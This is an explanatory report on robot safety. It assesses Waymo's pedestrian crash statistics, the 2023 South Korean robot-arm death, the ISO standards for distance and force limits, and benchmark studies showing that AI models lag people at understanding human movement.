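IIHS, the insurers' research group that tested automatic braking, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police, so IIHS researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, 22% of the 736 they assessed. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

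Those headline results cover all road users, so they support Waymo's pedestrian figures only indirectly. In the same results, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which is evidence against the worry that cautious robotaxis brake so often that other cars run into them.

The result varied by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. If drivers there report fewer minor crashes than IIHS assumed, human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers a different period and leaves out crashes that only damaged property.

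The IIHS study's analysis was independent, but the companies wrote the crash reports and Waymo supplied the mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge from the written descriptions in crash reports whether crashes were serious enough to report to the police. The model wrongly marked 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the description never mentioned the airbag, even though the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form. Researchers who rely on the descriptions alone will therefore undercount serious crashes.

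### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies the crash counts, the mileage and the benchmark, so there is good reason for suspicion. But the crash reports are compulsory, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The gap is also too large for a few missing reports to explain. For its true rate to match that of human drivers, Waymo would have to have left out more than 80 crashes that injured pedestrians, or more than 50 if the human rate is not corrected for unreported crashes. The count of three serious crashes is less certain, because Waymo does not count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report.

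Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's adjustment for location partly addresses this, but it compares areas of a city rather than individual streets, so it would miss any tendency of the cars to choose easier streets within an area. The results also provide little evidence about driving in snow, since none of the five places gets much.

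Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and many of the human-driven cars in the benchmark have no automatic braking. If none of the benchmark cars had pedestrian braking, and adding it to all of them cut pedestrian crashes by the 27% that IIHS found, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes would fall from 93 to about 68. Waymo's seven crashes would still be 90% below that number. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the expected number to 46, and Waymo's total would be 85% below it.

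The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These were liability claims, so the counts depend partly on whom insurers held responsible, and they do not separate pedestrians from other injured people.

Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive, and that there is no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers either. A careful driver would have to injure pedestrians at about one thirteenth of the average rate to match Waymo, which seems unlikely, though no one has measured it.

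Empty cars also distort some comparisons, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity and found that 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% for human drivers. When the driverless cars had passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They barely affect the pedestrian figures, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one.

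### What is known about other companies

Waymo's record is not evidence that other robotaxis are safe, because their sensors, software and operating rules differ. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo (including crashes with a supervising driver), 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. It could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so Cruise's crash rate could have been much higher than Waymo's, or lower.

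Jang avoided the problem by comparing the kinds of crash instead of how often crashes happened, using reports from all the US companies. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Without Waymo, the ratio for driverless cars was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be closer to one to two. This suggests that other companies' cars also keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't measure how often they hit pedestrians.

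Even less is known about China. The American reporting order does not apply there, and no Chinese operator appears to publish its injury crashes and driverless miles alongside a benchmark for local human drivers.

### Why raw crash counts mislead

Federal crash files include crashes in which a robotaxi played almost no part. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a Waymo stopped for a car entering the road. That car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, lists this as a Waymo crash with a cyclist that caused serious injury. The description is accurate, but anyone who read only that line would probably assume the Waymo had hit the cyclist.

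On 26 July in Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, crossed the double yellow line and struck an oncoming Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian, who had been pushing a cart across the street, was seriously injured, and the cause of the crash was still under investigation when ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) appeared.

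Waymo wrote the accounts behind both entries, so they deserve some caution. But removing crashes that seem to be someone else's fault would bias the comparison, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong. Waymo keeps such crashes in its totals, but it may classify some of them as "secondary crashes", a separate type with 23 injury crashes against an expected 55. The seven pedestrian crashes may therefore not include everyone on foot who was hurt.

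Raw injury counts also rise as a fleet grows. If Waymo drove five times as far at its current rate of pedestrian injuries per mile, it would injure about 35 pedestrians instead of seven.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Pedestrian deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is too short a distance for a useful comparison. Suppose that human drivers kill r pedestrians per mile and a fleet drives m miles. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it should kill r × m pedestrians on average, and the probability that it kills none is

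P(0) = e^(−r × m).

That probability has to be 5% or less for a death-free record to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. This happens when r × m reaches about 3, so the fleet needs to drive about m = 3/r miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026) projects that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts all road deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, which implies 3.33 trillion miles of driving and about 2.0 pedestrian deaths per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. The required distance rises as human drivers get safer. At the 2024 rate of 2.2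 deaths per billion miles, it would have been 1.4 billion miles.

At the 2025 rate, average human drivers would kill about 0.55 pedestrians over Waymo's 271.3 million miles and would have a 58% chance of killing none. Zero pedestrian deaths over that distance would therefore be very little evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately.

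Each death raises the distance a fleet needs:

| Pedestrian deaths | Miles needed to show a lower rate than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 | 2.3 billion |
| 2 | 3.1 billion |

It is not always obvious which deaths to count. On 7 August 2026 in Dallas, an SUV travelling at about 35 mph hit a man and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo car. He struck the Waymo's left rear side and later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault. According to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo had detected him about 150 feet away, after he stepped into the far side of the road. It slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph in case he crossed, and stopped immediately after the contact. Cruise's car in San Francisco had sped up in a similar situation and then driven on.

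This man would be included in a count of all pedestrian deaths involving contact with a Waymo, but probably not in a count of deaths caused by one. Either count is defensible if deaths involving human drivers are counted the same way, but causes are much harder to establish for thousands of human crashes. Waymo's published comparison does not include the Dallas crash because it covers neither that city nor that month.

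The national death rate is also a poor match for city robotaxis, because it includes driving on rural roads and freeways, where few people walk. If human drivers kill pedestrians at twice the national rate per mile on the streets Waymo uses, the distance needed falls to about 740 million miles.

If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and each still drives about 1,000 miles a week, the fleet could pass 1.5 billion miles in 2028. But a fleet that kills pedestrians at half the human rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a pedestrian death. Until then, the count of three serious crashes against an expected 58 is better evidence about severe harm, although that count covers everyone on the road, not just pedestrians.

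### How a safer fleet can still make unusual errors

A driverless fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still make errors that a human driver almost never would. In San Francisco, a Waymo ran over and killed a cat that had been underneath it for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. According to ArcaMax, critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The same blind spot could endanger a small child.

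Such errors can have little effect on an average. Cruise estimated the risk from its post-collision fault, which could make a car drag a person along the road, at one potentially serious collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such collisions over Waymo's 271 million miles. If all 27 injured a pedestrian, Waymo's total would rise from 7 to 34, still 63% below the human benchmark. A regulator who looked only at the average could therefore approve a fleet with this fault.

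Taking robotaxis off the road because their errors look strange would be the opposite mistake. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, average human drivers would injure many more pedestrians over the same miles, mostly in ordinary crashes that rarely make the news.

Unusual errors also matter because every car in a fleet can acquire the same fault at once. The software release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses reached most of the fleet within about a month, and an average based on years of older software did not predict it. Injury counts would be slow to reveal a new fault. At the current rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to injure one or two pedestrians in every 50 million miles, roughly the distance the fleet drove between April and June. If a bad update tripled that rate, the expected number would be about four. Investigators who suspected a fault only when a quarter had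 at least four injuries would miss the change in that quarter about 45% of the time. A single video of a car driving around a stopped school bus can expose the fault much sooner.

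## Robot arms at work: a death in South Korea and the calculation of a safe distance

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man against a conveyor belt. He was in his 40s, worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working. He died of head and chest injuries. News outlets around the world reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box of peppers, but a police official soon denied that it had.

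A car drives among people, so it has to predict what they will do. A robot arm usually stays in one place, and its owner can set it to stop when anything comes too close. The main question is what distance counts as too close, and engineers have a formula for calculating it.

### What the police said about the box

The arm was one of two at the plant that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The day after the death, police believed that the sensor had mistaken the man for a box and the gripper had seized him, according to asiae.co.kr's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. The Yonhap news agency also cited the police, and reports such as The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) carried its version abroad.

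By Thursday the police account had changed, according to Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the robot did not use advanced AI and was "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". A second official, who was unnamed and not authorised to speak, said security video indicated that the man had approached the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

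The later account is more likely to be right because it draws on the video, although it comes from an anonymous official. If it is right, the sensor correctly identified a box, which the man was holding. A sensor better at distinguishing boxes from people might not have saved him, but one that stopped the arm whenever anything unexpected came near could have.

Police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but they were still checking for defects and poor design. *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023) reports that a test of the robot had been delayed by two days because of a sensor problem. The plant's owner later called for a "precise and safe" system. No final finding on the cause appears to be public. The original story, that the robot mistook the man for a box, has persisted more than the correction. For example, the AI Incident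 Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, includes The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023).

"Human error" is an incomplete explanation. The man's job was to check a sensor, which usually requires the power to be on, and a well-designed workplace allows for mistakes during such checks.

### How robots usually injure workers

Deaths involving robots at work often happen during this kind of task. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths from official records. In at least 24 of them, someone was maintaining the robot. The records describe the task in 17 of those 24 cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

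Maintenance was involved in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Some of this rise may come from more detailed records, because the official summaries became much longer in 2011.

A fence protects people who stay outside it, but technicians have to go inside. After an early American robot death, CDC (1985) noted that the safeguard was probably less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry. Nobody at the plant seemed to have recognised that the back of the robot could crush someone against a fixed pole. In a similar accident in June 2025, an agency worker in Japan leaned into a welding line to check the equipment, and a transfer robot trapped him against the frame that held the parts. He died the following January (Shizuoka Labour Bureau, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, 2026).

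The safety switch on the gate, called an interlock, cannot detect someone who has gone in and shut the gate. In 2019 an American worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

The standard remedy is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody else can turn the power back on. This would also protect cleaners. In an earlier South Korean case that asiae.co.kr describes, a colleague accidentally started a robot while a woman was cleaning it, and the arm killed her.

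Lockout doesn't suit jobs that need the power on. For those, industrial robots have a manual mode that limits their speed. The press reports don't say which mode the arm in Goseong was in.

Most robot injuries are much less serious. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims and found that 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work. About a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and in at least 19% of cases the robot had no power, so better sensors would not have prevented injuries of either kind.

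Serious injuries more often involve crushing. South Korea recorded 355 casualties from industrial robots between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths, and in 53% of cases the robot caught or pinched the worker. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents in the United States and found that stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso.

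It is harder to tell whether arms without fences are more dangerous. Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the Ohio claims as involving "collaborative" work with a robot, but they applied the term to tasks such as welding and material handling. Their data also begin years before arms designed to share a workspace with people became common. More than half of the claims did not show whether the robot had a fence, and no one knows how many hours the workers spent near robots.

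### The protective separation distance

A robot arm can work without a fence if it slows or stops whenever something comes too close. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The sensor only has to detect that something is there, so the arm responds the same way to a person, a trolley or a box. The method treats a moving robot as dangerous and a stationary one as safe, which is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor but not for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops.

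The gap that the arm needs is its protective separation distance, S. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a standard figure for a fast walk. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

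| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | Robot's stopping distance, if it slows steadily | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| C | Intrusion allowance: how far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it | Assumed | 0.10 |
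| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.10 |
| **S** | **Protective separation distance** | | **1.09** |

The person's own movement makes up more than half of the total. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second would reduce the distance to 0.90 metres if it still took 0.3 seconds to stop. But a slower arm can usually stop sooner, and if the stopping time fell in proportion to its speed, the distance would be 0.51 metres.

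The intrusion allowance depends on where the sensor is. A laser scanner that sweeps at ankle height detects legs but not an outstretched arm, so designers commonly allow 0.85 metres or more. An allowance of 0.85 metres would raise the total in the example to 1.84 metres.

The formula also assumes that nobody runs. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs, which is more than the 1.09-metre gap.

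*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with a full-sized industrial arm and a prototype lidar developed for railways. Scanning and processing took 0.4 seconds, and the researchers allowed 0.512 seconds for the arm to stop. With those delays, the person and robot in the example above would have to be about 2.3 metres apart.

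The arm avoided a collision in every scenario, but in 3 of 12 measured trials it stopped with less than the required 20 centimetres to spare. In two of those trials a person was reaching towards the arm, and the system detected their hands too late in one and not at all in the other. The arm was moving at only 0.2 metres per second. The software's noise filter may have contributed to these failures, because it discarded small clusters of laser returns and a hand produces few returns. Even a system that doesn't have to recognise people faces a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

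Stopping for everything also slows the work, because vehicles that bring parts to the arm have to come close to it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* therefore proposes treating people and machines differently. This could make a factory more productive, but it would again make a worker's safety depend on correct classification. If the software mistook a worker for a vehicle, the arm might not slow down enough.

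### Limiting force and pressure instead

The alternative is to accept that the arm will sometimes touch people, detected or not, and make the contact too weak to injure them. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for 29 points on the body, including these:

| Part of the body | Maximum force (newtons) | Maximum pressure (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 110 |
| Middle of the forehead | 130 | 130 |
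| Breastbone | 140 | 120 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Pad of the index finger (dominant hand) | 140 | 300 |
| Thigh | 220 | 250 |

These limits apply when the robot traps part of the body. For a brief impact that pushes the person away, they double, except on the head and face.

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. A force of 140 newtons on the breastbone is acceptable if a padded surface spreads it over 10 square centimetres, but the pressure exceeds the limit if a corner concentrates the same force on 1 square centimetre.

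Designers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r.

Here F is the force limit for a brief impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_h and m_r are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms can then move at up to about 0.54 metres per second. A hand is light and moves away easily, so the same robot's limit for the hand is about 1.35 metres per second. A robot arm that might hit either must keep to the lower speed.

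This is why arms that rely on force limits tend to be slow and weak, and why the method would not have suited the plant in Goseong. The limit for the face is roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. An arm built to lift full boxes can probably push much harder than that, so it would need another safeguard to limit its force near people.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. ISO, the international standards body, set each limit at the 75th percentile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of earlier research and are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury, such as a bruise.

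The Mainz study included no children and, by design, nobody in poor health. Frail older people may bruise or break bones at forces that a healthy worker would tolerate. A robot arm that would hit an adult in the chest may hit a small child in the head. Shops and homes, unlike factories, can't keep children out, so designers who apply these limits to robots there have little evidence that the limits are safe for everyone.

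### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. ISO replaced the 2011 edition of both parts in 2025, and the new Part 2 is 223 pages long, according to ISO (2025).

The new edition includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and divides robots into two classes, with a test of maximum force for the less hazardous one. The 2011 edition explicitly required only a few safety functions, such as an emergency stop, while the new one requires more than twenty, according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*.

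IDEC notes that the standard also dropped the term "collaborative robot" and now refers to collaborative applications. The new wording makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can be lethal with a blade. A buyer can no longer treat a "collaborative" label on the arm as proof that the whole installation is safe.

The standard does not cover robots sold as consumer products, although their designers can use its principles. It is voluntary, but European machinery law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow such standards.

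### Why learned vision struggles to qualify as a safety sensor

A sensor that stops a robot has to keep working when part of it fails. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability from performance level a to e. Robot safety functions usually need level d and a design in which no single fault can disable the protection. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous operation. A safety laser scanner therefore checks itself constantly and stops the robot if it finds a fault.

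That failure rate covers equipment faults. Other standards cover whether a working sensor detects what it should. For example, a laser scanner must detect reference objects of a set size and reflectivity. An engineer can work out which object is hardest for a laser scanner to detect and test the scanner on it.

The worst case is much harder to find for a learned vision system, which is software trained on example images. The system may detect thousands of workers correctly and then miss one crouching in an unfamiliar jacket, even though nothing has broken. A second camera running the same software offers little protection because it is likely to make the same mistake. Retraining the software can also introduce new errors, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

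If workers approach a robot ten times an hour and the vision system misses one approach in 10,000, it misses one every 1,000 hours on average. That is a thousand times as often as level d allows for equipment faults. The system would have to miss fewer than one approach in 10 million to match that level. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million approaches without a miss, according to the rule of three. A thousand robots running around the clock could log that many in about four months, but only if the software stayed the same and someone checked for every miss. The result might not apply to a factory where the lighting or the workers' clothing was different.

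One way around the problem is to use learned vision only to make the robot more cautious. A certified scanner stops the arm at the protective separation distance, and the vision software can slow it earlier. If the software misses someone, the scanner still stops the arm.

However, much of the commercial appeal of learned vision is that it could let robots work faster. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes software that locates people's bodies and raises the robot's speed when they are far enough away. Factories otherwise tend to set one constant speed, low enough to be safe in the worst collision possible at that workstation. With the faster method, if the software missed an arm or head, the robot could move too fast to be safe, so the vision system itself would have to meet the reliability requirement.

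This barrier may not be permanent. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that technologies that once failed to meet safety requirements can qualify years later. Certified 3D camera systems have been on sale for years, but they generally detect whether a space is occupied without recognising what is in it. It is unclear whether any learned person detector had been certified to level d by late 2026. A certificate for an "AI safety camera" may cover only the processor or the development process, so a buyer has to check whether it also covers detecting people, and under what conditions.

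## Experiments on whether AI models understand human movement

A machine that keeps moving among people has to understand at least a little of what they are doing, unlike a robot arm that stops for anything nearby. It may have to tell someone waiting at a kerb from someone about to step off it, or a hand hovering over a cup from one holding it.

AI models do much worse than people on most tests of whether they understand human movement. But nearly all of these tests involve research software or general-purpose models, and a car's dedicated perception software could do better or worse.

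### Recognising people from moving dots

In the early 1970s the psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed people films of an actor in which only bright dots at the joints were visible. Viewers readily saw a person walking. Psychologists call the films point-light displays and the ability to recognize movement in them biological motion perception. The displays hide the face, clothes and background, so a viewer has to rely on how the dots move.

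A pedestrian at night in black clothes with reflective strips looks rather like a point-light display. This may be why two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing test failed to stop for a dummy dressed that way.

In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained video models on ordinary footage and then tested them on videos that showed people's movements only as dots. On one set of ten actions, six standard models scored between 9% and 17%, about what guessing would achieve. Their own model, which receives estimates of how each patch of the image moves rather than the images themselves, scored 43%.

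In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) ran a stricter test by turning videos of five exercises, such as push-ups and lunges, into moving noise. Each frame alone looks like random speckle, and only the movement between frames follows the original. In a second version, sparse dots also kept vanishing and reappearing elsewhere, which makes it harder to separate the person from the background. The 22 human participants and the models had trained only on ordinary videos.

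| | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Flickering dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 84% | 79% |
| MViTv2, a standard video model | 100% | 27% | 21% |
| Kumar and Giese's model | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| The same model without its "coherence gate" | 96% | 61% | 33% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The standard model scored perfectly on ordinary video but near chance without it, so it had probably learned what push-ups look like but very little about how the body moves during them.

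Kumar and Giese's model has one pathway for images and another for motion. The coherence gate makes the motion pathway ignore places where neighbouring points move in unrelated directions. It draws an arrow of length 1 in the direction that each of N neighbouring pixels is moving, and calculates

c = |n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N| / N.

If all the arrows point the same way, c is 1. If 81 pixels each move in a random direction, c is typically about 0.1. The model discards anything below 0.3. This removes most of the flicker but keeps arms and legs, because their points move together.

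The human scores may be slightly too high, because participants had already watched the same clips as ordinary video. But the gap between people and the standard models is far too large to be explained by this. The gap matters less for a driverless car, which measures movement by tracking positions with lidar and radar, than for a machine that relies on a general video model.

### What the UCLA researchers tested

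Developers are starting to equip robots with general models such as vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* reported that several leading vision-language models failed to recognize a person in a figure made of dots, and one described it as a constellation. Even the best models failed when researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees.

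This was an illustration in an essay and is weak evidence by itself. The dots were a single still image, without the movement that makes these displays easy for people. The essay, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025 preprint), argues that AI systems need something like a body and an awareness of its internal states. It also notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.0.

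Some of the same researchers ran a proper test in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025). They made point-light displays of 158 actions by one person and 70 interactions between two, and asked GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-VL to pick the right description from three. On the one-person actions, the models scored between 29% and 41%, compared with about 93% for people and 33% for guessing.

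However, only two people took the test, and the models received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, less time than most people need to take one step. Some labels, such as "nursery rhyme" and "violence", would be hard to identify from so little footage. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of what the models could do with a whole clip.

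### How people in a scene relate to each other

A robot in a corridor may also need to judge whether two people are talking or one is about to pass something to the other. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models with people on judgements like these.

The team, at Johns Hopkins University, used 250 three-second videos of everyday actions. At least ten people had rated each video on features such as the size of the scene, the distance between the people, whether they faced each other, whether they were acting together or communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. Four volunteers had also watched the videos while in a brain scanner.

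The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed a video, rather than asking it questions. They used 200 of the videos to fit a linear formula that predicted human ratings from those numbers, then tested the formula on the other 50 by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Because people don't fully agree with each other, the level of agreement between raters limited how well any model could be expected to do.

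Many of the 348 image models and eight video models reached that ceiling for features of the scene, such as its size. They did poorly on actions and social interaction. A model's size, design and training made little difference.

Language models predicted several of the social ratings better, but they worked only from sentences written by people who had watched the videos. This shows that a short description contains much of the social information, although a person had to extract it first.

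The brain scans showed a similar pattern. Vision models predicted activity well in regions that respond to objects and places, but less well in the "lateral stream", a set of regions on the side of the brain that respond to moving bodies and social interaction. Video models did better than image models in several lateral regions, while language models did badly in the lateral stream. No model matched both the ratings and the brain activity.

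The test used only 50 videos, so a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.68. Testing hundreds of models on the same videos does not remove this uncertainty. The models are also old. They include the video models SlowFast and TimeSformer, the image model CLIP, and language models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generations.

Predicting ratings is also different from avoiding collisions. A delivery robot can steer around two people without determining whether they are friends, as long as it can detect where they are and how they are moving. Social understanding becomes useful when the robot has to choose whether to pass between them or go around.

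### Position and facing direction

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, looked for what the vision models were missing. They used software to estimate, from the same videos, the three-dimensional positions of 45 joints on each of two people. The resulting 270 coordinates were better than 99% of the vision models at predicting how much the two people seemed to face each other, and better than 98% at predicting how much they were physically interacting.

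Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 numbers to 12, which gave only each person's position and facing direction. The average correlation with human ratings fell by just 0.03. When they also removed depth, the correlation was 0.29 lower than with all the joints. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models improved the average prediction of every rating, and the gain was largest for the rating of whether people were facing each other.

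This suggests that the models lack usable information about how far people are from the camera and which way they face. A car or robot with lidar measures position directly, so it would have to estimate only facing direction from images. But Qin and Isik averaged each person's pose over the whole clip, so their result concerns how people are arranged. Movement may add information that neither the 12 numbers nor the vision models capture.

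Training on human judgements seems to narrow the gap. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, collected over 49,000 judgements about which of three videos was the odd one out. Vision models trained on these judgements came closer to human choices, including on new videos. The conference abstract gives no figures for the improvement.

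### First-person video

*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test and covers newer models. It has 1,632 multiple-choice questions about video from head-worn cameras. The questions concern the wearer's own body, such as which hand they used or what they did next. Five people each answered every question and averaged 68.5%. The best of 37 models, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 50.0%, and guessing would score 25%.

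Among commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 44.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna 43.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 both 40.3%. Most of the other models tested can be downloaded by anyone and come from families such as Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. The benchmark has no results for the stronger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have.

The gap varies greatly between tasks. The scores below compare people with whichever model did best on that task, which flatters the models.

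| Task | People | Best model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting repetitions | 88.9% | 43.6% | 45.3 |
| What happened after a given repeat of an event | 67.4% | 42.0% | 25.4 |
| How the two hands work together | 78.3% | 53.0% | 25.3 |
| Direction of movement | 66.3% | 46.4% | 19.9 |
| Which hand did something | 90.5% | 74.6% | 15.9 |
| What one body part is doing while another acts | 50.3% | 51.4% | −1.1 |
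| What the person will do next | 34.5% | 44.5% | −10.0 |

Models matched or beat people only on the last two tasks. In both, the video often doesn't show the answer, because the body part is out of view or the action hasn't happened yet. People also have to guess, so being better at seeing movement doesn't help them much.

Some of the gap in counting probably arises because the models saw only 16 frames from each clip. The average clip lasts 35.6 seconds, so its frames are more than two seconds apart, and a person doing one jumping jack a second would complete two between frames. 24 of the 37 models tended to count too few, which is consistent with this explanation.

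Showing nine models 16 frames instead of one raised their average score by only 5.4 points, and using more than 16 added at most another half point. A single frame cannot show movement, so the models seem to get most of their answers from objects and posture. Tashkovska and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at combining evidence over time. That is probably right, although the gain in counting could be larger than the average across the 12 tasks, and even 64 frames are half a second apart in a typical clip.

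The models also favoured the answer "right hand". They averaged 78.8% accuracy when that was correct, but only 44.3% when the correct answer was "left hand". People were about equally accurate on both. Most people are right-handed, so the models' training data probably contained more right-handed actions, and the models default to "right hand" when the image is unclear. A robot with this bias would be wrong more often about left-handed people.

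Asking 12 of the models to reason at length before answering raised the scores of five by 1.0 to 10.2 points, while the other seven scored about the same or worse. Training on similar questions was more dependable. It raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 35.4% to 41.5%, and adding recorded body movements raised it to 42.4%.

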